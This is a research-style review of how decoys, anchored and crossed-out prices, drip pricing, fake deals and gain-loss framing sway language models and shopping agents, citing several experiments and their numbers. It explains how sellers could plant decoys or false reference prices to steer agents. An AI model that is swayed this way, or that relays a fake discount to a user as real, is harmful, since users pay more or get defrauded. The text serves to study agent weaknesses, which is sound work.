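The most direct evidence on agents comes from *Biased decisions of Large Language Models (LLM)* (2025), in which Kevin Bösch of Paderborn University tested the decoy effect on computer control agents, which are language models that work through a graphical interface. Decoys systematically influenced which products the agents chose. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), by Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, including Bösch, describes this result as initial evidence that effects known from text prompts can persist when a model acts in an interface.

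Halimeh and colleagues point out that an agent has to perceive a nudge on the rendered page, carry it through several steps of planning and then act on it, whereas a model answering a prompt does all of this in a single step. With the three pairs of headphones, an agent must match three prices and three ratings to the right products, then compare the $95 pair with the $90 pair closely enough to notice that one is better. Before buying, it may also open the page of a single product, where the decoy no longer appears. The decoy's effect could fade at any of these points, but Bösch's result shows that it can persist.

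Agents usually write down their reasoning as they go, which could also make a decoy stronger. Once an agent has noted that the $90 pair is cheaper and better than the $95 pair, the note stays in its memory as a point in favour of the $90 pair, while the $60 pair has no such note. Whether agents choose for this reason is an open question, and their written reasoning would be only partial evidence, because a model's stated reasons don't always match what drove its choice.

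Bösch's finding also weakens the objection that the decoy effect in the prompt experiments may be a by-product of their format, which often makes the model answer with a single letter. An agent that works through an interface and picks a product there is not answering in that format. The prompt experiments are still useful for finding out where a decoy has to be placed to work, because a researcher can easily repeat a prompt with the decoy in every possible position.

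### Where a decoy has to sit

Valkanova and Yordanov ran the most thorough of these experiments, which covered hiring for six occupations. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, to act as a fair and experienced recruiter and choose one candidate. For a nursing job, the first candidate had 3 years' experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and the second had 6 and 3. The decoy had 2 and 5, so it was worse than the first candidate in both respects but worse than the second only in clinical decision-making.

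The prompt stated that the two qualifications were equally important, and the two real candidates were level overall, so the decoy gave no information about which of them was better.

To cancel the models' strong preferences for certain positions and letters, the researchers used all six orders of the candidates. They read GPT-3.5's choice probabilities directly from the model and drew 100 answers per order from GPT-4, or 600 per condition. The decoy raised the target's chances in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in all but mechanical engineer with GPT-4. The average effect was larger with GPT-4, and each of its five increases was significant at the 1% level. With 600 answers per condition, a share near one half has to move by about 7 percentage points to reach that level, so the effects on GPT-4 were probably well above the 1% effect in the wine data. However, a choice between just two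 candidates is also much easier to sway than a choice from a shelf of wine.

The researchers then moved the decoy through every combination of the two qualifications. When only one candidate dominated the decoy, that candidate gained. A decoy who was worse than both had little influence. This pattern is hard to explain as general confusion from a longer list, because the number of candidates stayed the same while the direction of the shift depended on which candidate the decoy resembled and lost to.

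The strength of the effect also depended on the details of the decoy. With years of experience, the effect was strongest when the decoy was worse than the target on both counts. With academic degrees, it was strongest when the decoy had the same degree as the target and was worse on the other qualification. This also explains the mechanical engineer result, since GPT-4 showed the effect there too once the decoy had the target's degree. For GPT-3.5, the effect was larger when the decoy and the target had the same gender, indicated in the prompt only by "his" or "her". A shared feature that is irrelevant to the job seems to make the two candidates easier to compare. A shared brand or colour might do the same for products, but nobody has established that for shopping agents.

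Valkanova and Yordanov also tried *phantom decoys*, candidates who were better than the target but could not get the job because they had no work permit. These also tended to help the target, though less consistently than ordinary decoys. The equivalent in a web shop is a better model marked "sold out".

GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect. When the added candidate had 1 year of one qualification and 8 of the other, the 3-and-6 candidate became the balanced choice and gained share. When the added candidate was the most balanced of the three, the target's share fell markedly. Adding up ranks can't produce this pattern, so it can't fully explain GPT-4's choices. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the attraction effect.

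Valkanova and Yordanov note that an applicant could exploit the decoy effect by sending in a second, worse CV. Similarly, a marketplace seller could list a slightly worse and slightly more expensive version of a product next to the one they want to sell. Decoys also arise unintentionally, such as when last year's model stays on the site at nearly the old price, or when a reseller offers the same headphones for $5 more with slower delivery.

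### Other tests on text

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for four effects: similarity, attraction, compromise and *repulsion*, in which an inferior option reduces choices of the product that beats it. The models showed all four, though the regions in which each one occurred differed somewhat from the human pattern. The models remained sensitive to context when asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons instead of a decision. So even when an agent only recommends and the user decides, a decoy may already have shaped the recommendation the user starts from.

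Because decoys can cause either attraction or repulsion, dominance alone doesn't predict which way a given decoy will shift choices. A seller would have to test a planned decoy on the agents in question, and a decoy that works on one model might backfire on another.

Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, studied ratings instead of choices. People and language models judged the credibility of information about COVID-19, with or without a decoy among the search results. The decoy was a more blatant piece of misinformation, and it could raise the rating of another false item. This happened across more conditions and topics with the models than with people. Larger and newer models were better overall at telling true from false, but more prone to this error. One rating can rise without another falling, so the result doesn't show a breach of regularity.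 It does suggest that a worse item can make another item look better on its own, and not only relative to a rival.

In a product-choice test with prices and qualities, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024) found the decoy effect in models trained to follow instructions.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence on whether an agent that knew its user well would respond to decoys as that user does. The researchers built *digital twins* of real people by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, including 48 from experiments on biases. They then asked the people and the twins the same new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The answers of twins and people correlated at only 0.20 on average. Twins given the full profile weren't significantly more accurate than twins given only a few demographic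 facts. Both were about 75% accurate, compared with 63% for random answers.

Peng and colleagues identify "hyper-rationality" as one of the distortions. If that extended to decoys, twins would respond to them less than their human originals do. But the averages cover topics from politics to luxury goods, so they are weak evidence about decoys in particular. It is safer to infer that a long user profile doesn't give an agent its user's particular quirks, so a decoy's effect on an agent probably depends more on the model than on the person it shops for.

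### Similar options that are not worse

A test of the decision model Jev produced the opposite of an attraction effect. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, fixed their hypotheses, test items and analysis code before measuring anything, then made 299,463 calls to the model. The tasks involved classification rather than shopping. For example, Jev had to choose between the right topic for a bank customer's message and the strongest wrong one. The researchers then added another topic and measured the change in the log-odds between the original two.

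Adding an option similar to the wrong answer took probability from the wrong answer and moved the log-odds towards the right one by 0.099 (95% confidence interval 0.073 to 0.124). This is the opposite of an attraction effect, which would have helped the answer that the new option resembled. If the two answers had started with equal probability, the shift would give the right answer about 52.5% of their combined probability. The shift was nearly twice as large when the new option came first in the list. Adding an option similar to the right answer made no detectable difference when the new option came last.

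This is a similarity effect, and it doesn't contradict the hiring study, because the added topics were similar but not inferior. Topics have no price or rating on which one could dominate another. At least for Jev on these tasks, resemblance alone was not enough to attract choices, so the decoy's inferiority seems to matter.

The two effects have opposite results for a seller. A near-twin that some agents would buy takes sales from the target, while one that no agent would buy takes none and may help the target sell. The invented $95 pair is the second type, since it sells in only 2% of runs. At $91 with 4.6 stars, it might sell considerably more often, because an agent can overlook a one-dollar difference.

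Rajput and colleagues also added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, roughly as if a seller had listed one product twice. The right answer's share fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%. If independence held, the duplicate would have gained its own full share and the right answer would have fallen to about 49%. The wrong answer and its paraphrase together received 36.0%, up from 34.4% for the wrong answer alone, and the paraphrase got about a third of that total. These results suggest that a seller would gain little from Jev by filling a page with duplicates, but much more from a system that scores every option separately and then divides the probability in proportion. Kev-4B, one such system in the test, came close to what independence predicts.

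Irrelevant options can still affect Jev. Even a topic from an unrelated field, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically moved the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23, compared with a variation of 0.15 to 0.17 between identical runs. A small language model that read all the options in one prompt was much less stable, with typical shifts of 0.70 to 1.10. Browsing agents also read many options together, so in this respect they are more like that model than like Kev-4B.

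Judging each option by a separate yes-or-no question made Jev's scores almost entirely independent of the list. But picking the highest-scoring option gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the list. Seeing the alternatives side by side evidently helps a model in some ways, and a method that removes the comparison also removes that help.

### A page with dozens of products

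Most of these experiments offer two options and then three. A search for headphones returns dozens, and on such a page decoys are everywhere before any seller plants one. If prices and ratings were unrelated, the expected number of products that no other product dominates on a page of n would be

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For 40 products this comes to about 4.3, so about 36 are worse than another product in both respects. On real sites better products tend to cost more, so fewer are dominated, but many still will be. Each dominated product may make the products that beat it more attractive, but much of this effect should cancel out, so one more decoy would change little. The rank-counting chooser leads to the same conclusion. An added decoy still lowers the competitor by one rank, but the difference between 40 and 41 matters less than the one between 3 and 4. The small effect in the wine data,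 with 5 to 20 wines per set, fits this reasoning, but it could have other explanations.

Longer lists do not generally make choices more stable. When Rajput and colleagues added more topics from the same field, the typical shift in Jev's log-odds grew from 0.26 with 4 options to 0.54 with 32, close to the 0.57 in the invented headphone example. With unrelated topics, the shift reached 1.02 at 255 options. Its direction varied from item to item, so most of this was instability that a seller could not easily steer. On average, however, unrelated topics lowered the odds of the right answer, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%.

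Decoys are hard to test on a full page because adding one removes another product. The ACES mock shop, for example, has only eight places. The target may then gain because a rival has gone, which doesn't violate regularity, since that rule applies only when all the original options remain. An experimenter can control for this by putting an ordinary product in the decoy's place on the comparison page. But Jev's response to unrelated topics suggests that no filler is quite neutral, so the test would need many different fillers.

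The decoy's effect may depend most on how the agent shortens the list. An agent that first removed every product plainly worse than another would drop the $95 headphones before choosing. Agents can't be relied on to do this, since the models in ACES sometimes passed over a plainly better listing. If an agent instead shortlists the three listings that best match the words of the request, the $60, $90 and $95 pairs may all be included. The agent then faces the same three-way choice as in the laboratory, even though the page listed forty products.

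## Anchored prices

A shop can also change how a price looks without adding a decoy. A shop selling headphones for $90 could print a crossed-out "$130" above the price or list a $300 studio model first. If it lets buyers haggle, its sales bot could open at $120. The page will also contain numbers unrelated to price, such as the 150 in a model name. All four numbers are possible anchors, but a careful shopper would learn different things from them.

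A former price shows what the headphones usually cost only if it is true, and an agent often can't tell whether it is from the page alone. The $300 model gives some idea of the range of prices but is little help in judging whether the $90 pair is good value. It is also an extra option at the top of the list, so it could cause a compromise effect or a position effect as well as anchoring. A clean test would vary only its price. The $120 opening offer indicates what the seller hopes to get, though the seller chose it knowing that buyers would read it this way. The 150 in the model name gives no information about value, so any response to it is a bias.

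### Anchoring in people, and how to measure it

The best-known experiment on anchoring used a plainly irrelevant number. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, then asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. The subjects then estimated the percentage. Their median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

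Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec applied the idea to shopping in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They had students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, say whether they would buy various products at that price, and then state the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. But nearly all of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, whatever their digits, so the anchor changed how much they would pay while leaving their ranking of similar products mostly intact. Later experiments found weaker effects on what people will pay. In 2012, for example, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported only weak anchoring for ordinary consumer goods.

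If an agent behaved like these students, an irrelevant number that affected every product equally would mostly change how much the agent was willing to spend. A crossed-out price on one product would be more likely to change which product the agent chose.

The *anchoring index* measures the strength of the effect:

index = (mean answer after high anchor − mean answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

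An index of 0 means that the anchor has no effect, and an index of 1 means that the answers move one for one with it. (Psychologists often use medians instead of means. The medians from the wheel of fortune give an index of 20/55, or 0.36.) Suppose an agent values some headphones at $82 on average after seeing an anchor of $50, and at $112 after an anchor of $150. The index is 30/100, or 0.30, so each extra dollar on the anchor adds 30 cents to the estimate. The agent would give these answers if it started with its own estimate of about $95.70 and averaged it with the anchor, giving the anchor a weight of 0.30.

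Whether 0.30 is too high depends on what the anchor is. Suppose the agent's own estimate of the usual price has a standard error of $20, and an honest former price indicates it with an independent standard error of $30. The most accurate combination gives the former price a weight of

20² / (20² + 30²) = 0.31

An index of 0.30 would then be almost exactly right. The same index would be a large bias if the anchor were a number in a model name, which should have no weight. Models seem to treat prices as evidence about the market. Buecheler and colleagues cite simulations in which changing a product's price in the prompt could change the prices the model assumed for competitors.

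The index also requires a numerical answer, but a browsing agent usually picks an option instead. Bargaining is an exception because it ends in a price.

### Sellers that open high

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models negotiate over 161 items from a dataset of Craigslist bargaining. One model played the seller and the other the buyer. Each had a target price and a randomly assigned personality, and they exchanged up to 20 messages. The researchers ran 322 negotiations in each of three conditions. In the baseline, neither side received advice about tactics. In the second, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price. In the third, they also told the buyer that the seller was using this tactic.

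They scored each deal by the buyer's utility:

u(p) = (p_max − p) / (p_max − p_target)

Here p is the agreed price, p_target is the buyer's target and p_max is the highest price counted as acceptable for the buyer. Utility is 1 at p_target, 0 at p_max and negative above p_max. The researchers set p_max 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's and used it only for scoring, so the agents never saw it. In one negotiation over an apartment, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550, so p_max was $2,244. A deal at $2,150 gives the buyer a utility of 0.13, and a deal at $2,450 gives −0.29.

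The table shows each buyer's average utility. The seller's utility is always 0.57 minus the buyer's. For example, the GPT-4o seller's utility rose from 0.61 to 0.98 when the seller opened with a high price, and was 0.92 when the buyer knew about the tactic.

| Buyer | Seller | Baseline | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
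| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| QwQ | Qwen2.5 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Every buyer did worse when the seller opened high. Based on these utilities, GPT-4o's average deal went from 73% to 99% of the way between the buyer's target price and the seller's, and Llama 3's went from 41% to 85%. GPT-4o lost less utility than Llama 3, but it had less to lose because it was already paying more in the baseline.

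Warning the buyer helped in every pairing, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o recovered only 0.06 of the 0.38 it had lost, while Qwen2.5 recovered about half of its loss.

The last two buyers, o1 and QwQ, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, but their results only partly support this. Without a warning, o1 lost 0.40 when the opening offer was high, slightly more than GPT-4o did against the same seller, although o1 got better prices than GPT-4o in all three conditions. A warning halved o1's loss. QwQ, which is based on Qwen2.5, lost 0.26 compared with Qwen2.5's 0.41, and a warning removed the loss.

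The opening number may not have caused all of these losses. In the apartment example, a GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550 in the baseline and settled for $2,150. When instructed to open high, it started at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The opening offer rose by $200 and the final price by $300, which gives an anchoring index of 1.5. If the buyer had only been averaging the opening offer with its own estimate, the index could not exceed 1. The two conversations may differ by chance, but the instruction may also have made the seller slower to concede, which would raise the final price even without anchoring. A researcher could separate the effect of anchoring from that of slower concessions by having a scripted seller make different opening offers and then identical concessions.

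The buyers' reported satisfaction was a poor measure of how well they had done. After each negotiation, both agents answered a 16-question satisfaction survey designed for people. In 32 of 50 sampled GPT-4o negotiations where the seller's high opening offer led to a higher price, the buyer reported more satisfaction than in the baseline. The researchers suggest that the buyer treated talking the seller down from a high offer as a success. The buyer's assigned personality was not significantly related to how much it lost.

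These models are old by the standards of late 2026. Also, a buyer that doesn't negotiate would have to pay the opening offer, whereas nobody has to pay a crossed-out price. We therefore can't use the simulations to estimate how much a "was" price is worth to a shop.

### Crossed-out prices on a page

There is little direct evidence on crossed-out prices. One experiment reports results for them separately, and another combines them with other kinds of promotion. Most of the remaining evidence for anchoring in language models comes from bargaining or from judgment and estimation tasks, such as the college admissions and financial assessments that Takenami and colleagues cite. In the price-equivalent audit described earlier, Buecheler and colleagues tested added sentences and left the displayed price information unchanged, so the audit didn't test crossed-out prices.

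The direct test of anchored prices comes from *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article by Sabbah and Acar (2026). According to the Global Retail Alliance, they built a simulated shop with products in a grid and had two OpenAI models (GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini) and two Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro) choose phones, fitness watches, washing machines and mouse pads. They ran 1,000 rounds for each model and product, 16,000 in total, and varied eight promotions: crossed-out prices, countdown timers, scarcity notices, purchase counts, vouchers, bundles, guarantees and star ratings.

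Sabbah and Acar found that only star ratings consistently influenced the models as they influence people. Crossed-out prices, like scarcity notices, had inconsistent or negative effects. A high former price should help a product sell if it makes the selling price look cheap, so these results are evidence against a general anchoring effect of this kind. They are not evidence that the models ignored the crossed-out prices, because ignoring them would have produced no effect rather than a negative one.

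A negative effect has at least two possible explanations. A model may treat a large discount as a sign of poor quality or a dishonest seller. Or it may misread the price, which is easy when software has reduced the page to text and removed the line through the old price. An agent that mistook the old $130 price for the selling price would have a good reason to avoid the $90 headphones. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by asking the agent what it would pay at checkout.

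The second experiment, reported in *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on complete shopping trips. The agents search, compare products and place an order in nine imitation marketplaces for goods and services ranging from groceries to short-term lodging. The main test has 52 tasks with about 70 products each. Every request combines fixed requirements, such as a maximum price, with preferences, such as the lightest weight, and exactly one product meets all the requirements and is the best on every preference. This let the researchers count how often an agent bought the right product without judging how the user would trade price against weight.

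Each marketplace has a neutral control version and a second version with the same products and prices. The second version uses eight techniques to favour a randomly chosen set of products that never includes the right one. Besides promotions and late fees, the techniques include sponsored placement, biased ranking, scarcity notices and preselected extras. Across five families of models, agents bought the right product in 78.6% of trips in the control version and 17.3% of trips with all eight techniques turned on.

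Li and colleagues tested each technique separately in the general shop, using GPT-5.6-Sol at low reasoning effort for 60 trips per condition. The model bought the right product in all 60 control trips and in 56 (93.3%) of the trips with promotions alone. If promotions had no effect and the four failures had occurred at random across the 120 trips, all four would have fallen in the same condition about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that promotions affected this model. Sponsored placement had a much larger effect, reducing the share of correct purchases to 63.3%.

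The promotions combined discount badges, reference prices and descriptions that highlighted selected attributes, so we can't tell which of these caused the four failures. The researchers used only real catalogue prices as reference prices. They promoted only the favoured products, as a shop trying to sell those products would.

The requests in CAVEAT give a reference price little chance to affect the agent's choice. When a user wants the lightest laptop under $1,000, the laptop's earlier price is irrelevant to the request. A reference price could matter more when the request is to "buy a good pair of headphones", because the agent has to decide what counts as good value. This would need a separate test, though, because crossed-out prices had no consistent positive effect in Sabbah and Acar's experiment either.

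### Costs that appear late

CAVEAT also uses *drip pricing*, in which a shop shows part of the price at first and the rest later. The search results show the true price of a product's basic version, but only the product page gives the price of the version the user asked for. Suppose a user wants the cheapest laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. One laptop appears in the results at $800 but costs $980 with that much memory, and another costs $900 with the memory included. An agent that compares only the prices in the search results will choose the first laptop and pay $80 too much.

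With drip pricing alone, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the right product in 50 of 60 trips. All ten failures would fall in one condition by chance only about 0.1% of the time, so the evidence for this effect is much stronger than the evidence for the effect of promotions. GPT-5.6-Terra, a weaker model in the same family, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 trips, always the drip-priced one.

An agent misled by drip pricing may simply have missed the full price or failed to use it, rather than anchored on the lower number. An anchored agent would know that the laptop costs $980 and still treat it as cheaper than it is. Other agents may never see the $980, or may see it and compare the $800 anyway. Li and colleagues found 23 trips, across several conditions and models, in which an agent found the right product but rejected it because it misread, forgot or misjudged an important fact. Most often, it confused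 the list price with the price payable. This points to errors in reading and bookkeeping, which an agent could fix by writing down the full price of each candidate before comparing them. The researchers also raised scores considerably with more reasoning effort and with a procedure for checking the evidence before buying.

An agent may also miss a price comparison because it never requests the necessary information. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested this with Tool-Lab, a simulated shop where a model must request each piece of product information separately. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* that eight models chose between coffee products with different prices and package sizes. The researchers varied whether the goal was vague or was to get the lowest price per unit of weight, and whether each request carried a simulated cost of $10.

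| Goal | Chose the lowest unit price: free inspection | Chose the lowest unit price: $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and inspection had a cost, the models often did not check the package weight, which is needed to calculate the unit price. A 340-gram bag at $9.99 then looks cheaper than a 500-gram bag at $12.50, even though the smaller bag costs $2.94 per 100 grams and the larger one costs $2.50.

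The models also often left out the cents, which Tool-Lab gave in a separate field from the dollars. An agent that requests only the dollars sees $9.99 as $9. Shops price goods just below a round number hoping people will make a similar mistake, but the models' error is partly a product of the unusual format. The researchers repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field, and models could still leave out the package weight.

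The drop from 89% to 29% doesn't necessarily show poor judgment. If the user really had to pay $10 for each detail, spending it to save less than a dollar on coffee would be foolish. Comparing the two goals is more useful because it shows that the models could compare unit prices. When inspection cost $10, naming the unit price in the goal raised correct choices from 29% to 83%. Commercial shopping agents don't usually charge for looking at a page, but each extra page takes time and computing power, and an agent that tries to finish quickly may skip the same details.

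### False discounts

US regulators treat a misleading reference price as deceptive because it leads people to believe they are saving money when they aren't. The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing*, which date from the 1960s, allow a seller to advertise a former price if it genuinely offered the product at that price for a reasonable period. The advertised bargain is false if the seller invented the former price or raised it briefly to announce a reduction, even if the selling price is fair. The agency's 2025 rule on fees addresses drip pricing by requiring businesses that sell live-event tickets or short-term lodging to show the total price up front. Li and colleagues point out that both practices can mislead even when each statement is true.

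False reference prices raise a different problem from honest ones, because an agent that believes an invented former price of $130 may be reasoning sensibly from a false fact. That would make it gullible rather than biased, so a model could resist every irrelevant anchor and still be misled by a fake discount.

*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), published in the trade publication Search Engine Journal on November 25, 2026, suggests that many agents don't reliably reject fake deals. In the test, nine AI models made a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping trips and bought an "obviously fake" deal on 37% of them, though Claude Opus never bought it. If the trips were divided equally, each model made 684, and the other eight models bought the deal about 42% of the time on average. With no fake-deal purchases in 684 trips, Claude Opus's true rate under the same conditions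 would probably be below 0.5%.

The fake part of this deal may not have been a former price, since a deal can also be fake because the shop is a scam, the product is counterfeit or the offer is impossible. Even if the former price was false, the 37% figure alone wouldn't measure anchoring, because some agents might have bought the same product at the same selling price without it. Measuring the effect of the false price would require a matched page without it. Trade research like this can usefully cover many models quickly, and Manic's test has far more trips than each of CAVEAT's single-technique conditions. But more trips can't make up for the missing comparison, so the result is best read as a sign that models differ widely in how well they spot a bad deal.

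Agents can also pass a false anchor on to their users. In *Cozy sweater cold scam*, the security company F-Secure describes asking ChatGPT about a sweater from a fraudulent advertisement. ChatGPT found the shop and reported that the sweater was on sale for $59.99, down from $199, with only six left. It mentioned some negative reviews and recommended paying by credit card, but presented the discount as real. A single anecdote doesn't show how often this happens. But when a user has to approve a purchase, a false former price in the agent's summary can anchor the user even if it didn't affect the agent's own choice.

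## Gain and loss wording

Gain-loss wording changes how a fact is described but not the fact itself, such as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" instead of "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". This makes it easier to judge how much of an agent's response is reasonable than with decoys and crossed-out prices, which can carry real information.

One remaining objection is that people don't pick their words at random. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) summarises research by Sher and McKenzie, who argue that speakers tend to mention a property when there is more of it than they expected. Someone who calls a glass half full hints that they expected it to be empty. Similarly, "9 out of 10 keep it" hints that buyers keep fewer of the other products. On a shopping page, the hint carries little information because a seller wants to use the flattering version whatever the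 usual rate is. It could hardly justify the 22.3% premium that GPT-4o accepted for the "keep it" wording in the tests by Buecheler and colleagues.

### Risky choices and single attributes

The best-known framing problem comes from *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. In the gain version, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The loss version describes the same outcomes as deaths, so 400 people die for certain under the first programme, and the second has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. According to *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, 72% of people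 chose the certain programme in the gain version, but 78% chose the gamble in the loss version.

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, distinguished this *risky-choice framing* from *attribute framing*, which rewords a single feature of one thing and involves no gamble. In one of Kühberger's examples, ground beef is described as either 80% lean or 20% fat. Their typology also includes *goal framing*, which presents an action as a way either to gain something or to avoid losing it ("order today and save $10", "wait and you lose your $10 discount"). Kühberger reports that the effects of goal framing on people are very small and mostly not significant.

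Shopping pages mainly use attribute framing, where a seller describes a single feature in either positive or negative terms. Examples are return rates, fat content and the share of flights that leave on time. Risky choices tend to come up at checkout, when a shop offers insurance, an extended warranty or a refundable fare.

In people, the evidence for framing effects is stronger for risky choices than for attributes. A meta-analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem found that 63% of people chose the certain option under gain wording and 41% under loss wording. For attributes, Kühberger knows of only one meta-analysis, which covers 25 studies of food. Positive wording raised people's opinion of a food by 0.82 standard deviations but their intentions towards it by only 0.05. Attribute framing weakens or disappears once people have tried the product, which a browsing agent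 can't do.

Attribute wording can still change serious choices. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When they saw how many patients survived each treatment, 18% preferred radiation. When they saw the same results as the number who died, 44% did. The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients.

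### Prospect theory

The usual explanation for the disease problem is *prospect theory*, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. It assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional unit matters less the further it is from that point. Kühberger gives a later version of the value function, with parameters estimated from people's choices:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

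Saving 200 people for certain then has a value of about 106, compared with about 93 for a one-in-three chance of saving 600, so the certain option has the higher value. Losing 400 people for certain has a value of about −439, compared with about −418 for a two-in-three chance of losing 600, so the gamble has the higher value. These figures leave out the theory's adjustment of probabilities. The factor of 2.25 represents *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. It applies to both options in the loss version, so the switch in preference comes entirely from the curvature.

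People prefer beef labeled "80% lean" to the same beef labeled "20% fat". The common explanation for this effect, called attribute framing, is that a positive word brings positive associations to mind. Prospect theory doesn't explain the preference, because neither label involves a risk.

### Six models and seven cards

A browsing agent can usually open another page before it decides, and reading more might reduce the effect of wording. Aadithya Chandramouli and Jeremy Gernand of Pennsylvania State University tested this in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. They wrote four scenarios, each with 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of equipment in a storm and hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option keeps a third for certain. The risky option keeps everything or nothing, with a one-in-three chance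 of keeping everything in two scenarios and a chance of between 10% and 50% in the other two.

Each scenario also had a mirrored version with the opposite wording, so every topic appeared as both a gain and a loss. Each original had two paraphrases to test whether the results depended on the exact sentences. Before choosing, a model could open information cards on matters such as cost, timing, reliability and the worst case. There were seven cards, and the limit was set at zero, two, three or four. The model had to name the cards before seeing their text. With 30 runs for each combination, and one run excluded, the six models made 11,519 choices.

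The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording. It covers the original and mirrored scenarios but excludes the paraphrases. The gaps are differences between unrounded shares.

| Model | Safe choices with no cards: gain / loss | Gap: no cards | Gap: 2 cards | Gap: 3 cards | Gap: 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
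| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With no cards, every model's gap was larger than the 22 points typical of people. All six gaps were smaller with two cards. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap had fallen to 4 points and Llama 4 Maverick's to 32, but GPT-4o-mini's had risen to 66, higher than with no cards. The researchers counted a gap as practically negligible only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only two of the 18 results with cards met this standard, GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two.

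For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak described in deaths. Across the three conditions with cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 66 of 90 runs of this version (73%) and GPT-4o in 59 (66%), compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. This version closely resembles the famous 1981 problem, so the models may have recognised it from their training data, or they may have reacted to the mention of deaths. With the outbreak excluded, neither model's gap exceeded 3 points in the conditions with cards.

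Gain and loss wording also changed GPT-4o-mini's choices about money, which is more worrying in a shopping agent. With cards, it chose the safe option in all 90 runs when that option was described as preserving $200,000 of a $600,000 reserve fund, but in only 19 of 90 when it was described as losing $400,000. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time under both wordings.

The large drop from no cards to two cards is hard to interpret because part of it may come from the prompt format. Models with no cards answered in one turn, while models with cards first chose what to read and then answered. The format stayed the same from two cards to four, and the gap shrank in four models and grew in two.

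The cards also favoured the safe option. Most of their details counted against the gamble, such as a later start or worse side effects, and the models mostly opened the cards on reliability and the worst case. The models with cards already chose the safe option at least 96% of the time under gain wording, so a push towards safety could hardly raise that share. It could still raise the share under loss wording, which would shrink the gap even if the wording mattered as much as before. This seems to have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its gap fell from 27 points to 7, but in a regression that included the paraphrases, loss wording reduced the odds of a safe choice by a factor of about eight both with no cards and with four.

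The cards may also have worked by completing the description. "200 people are saved" leaves out the other 400, and the worst-case card adds what happens to them. Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappears in people when the description of the safe option covers both groups. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tested 81 pairs of descriptions on two samples of people and found that such omissions explain only part of the effect. If the cards worked by adding this information, one extra phrase could replace several of an agent's page visits.

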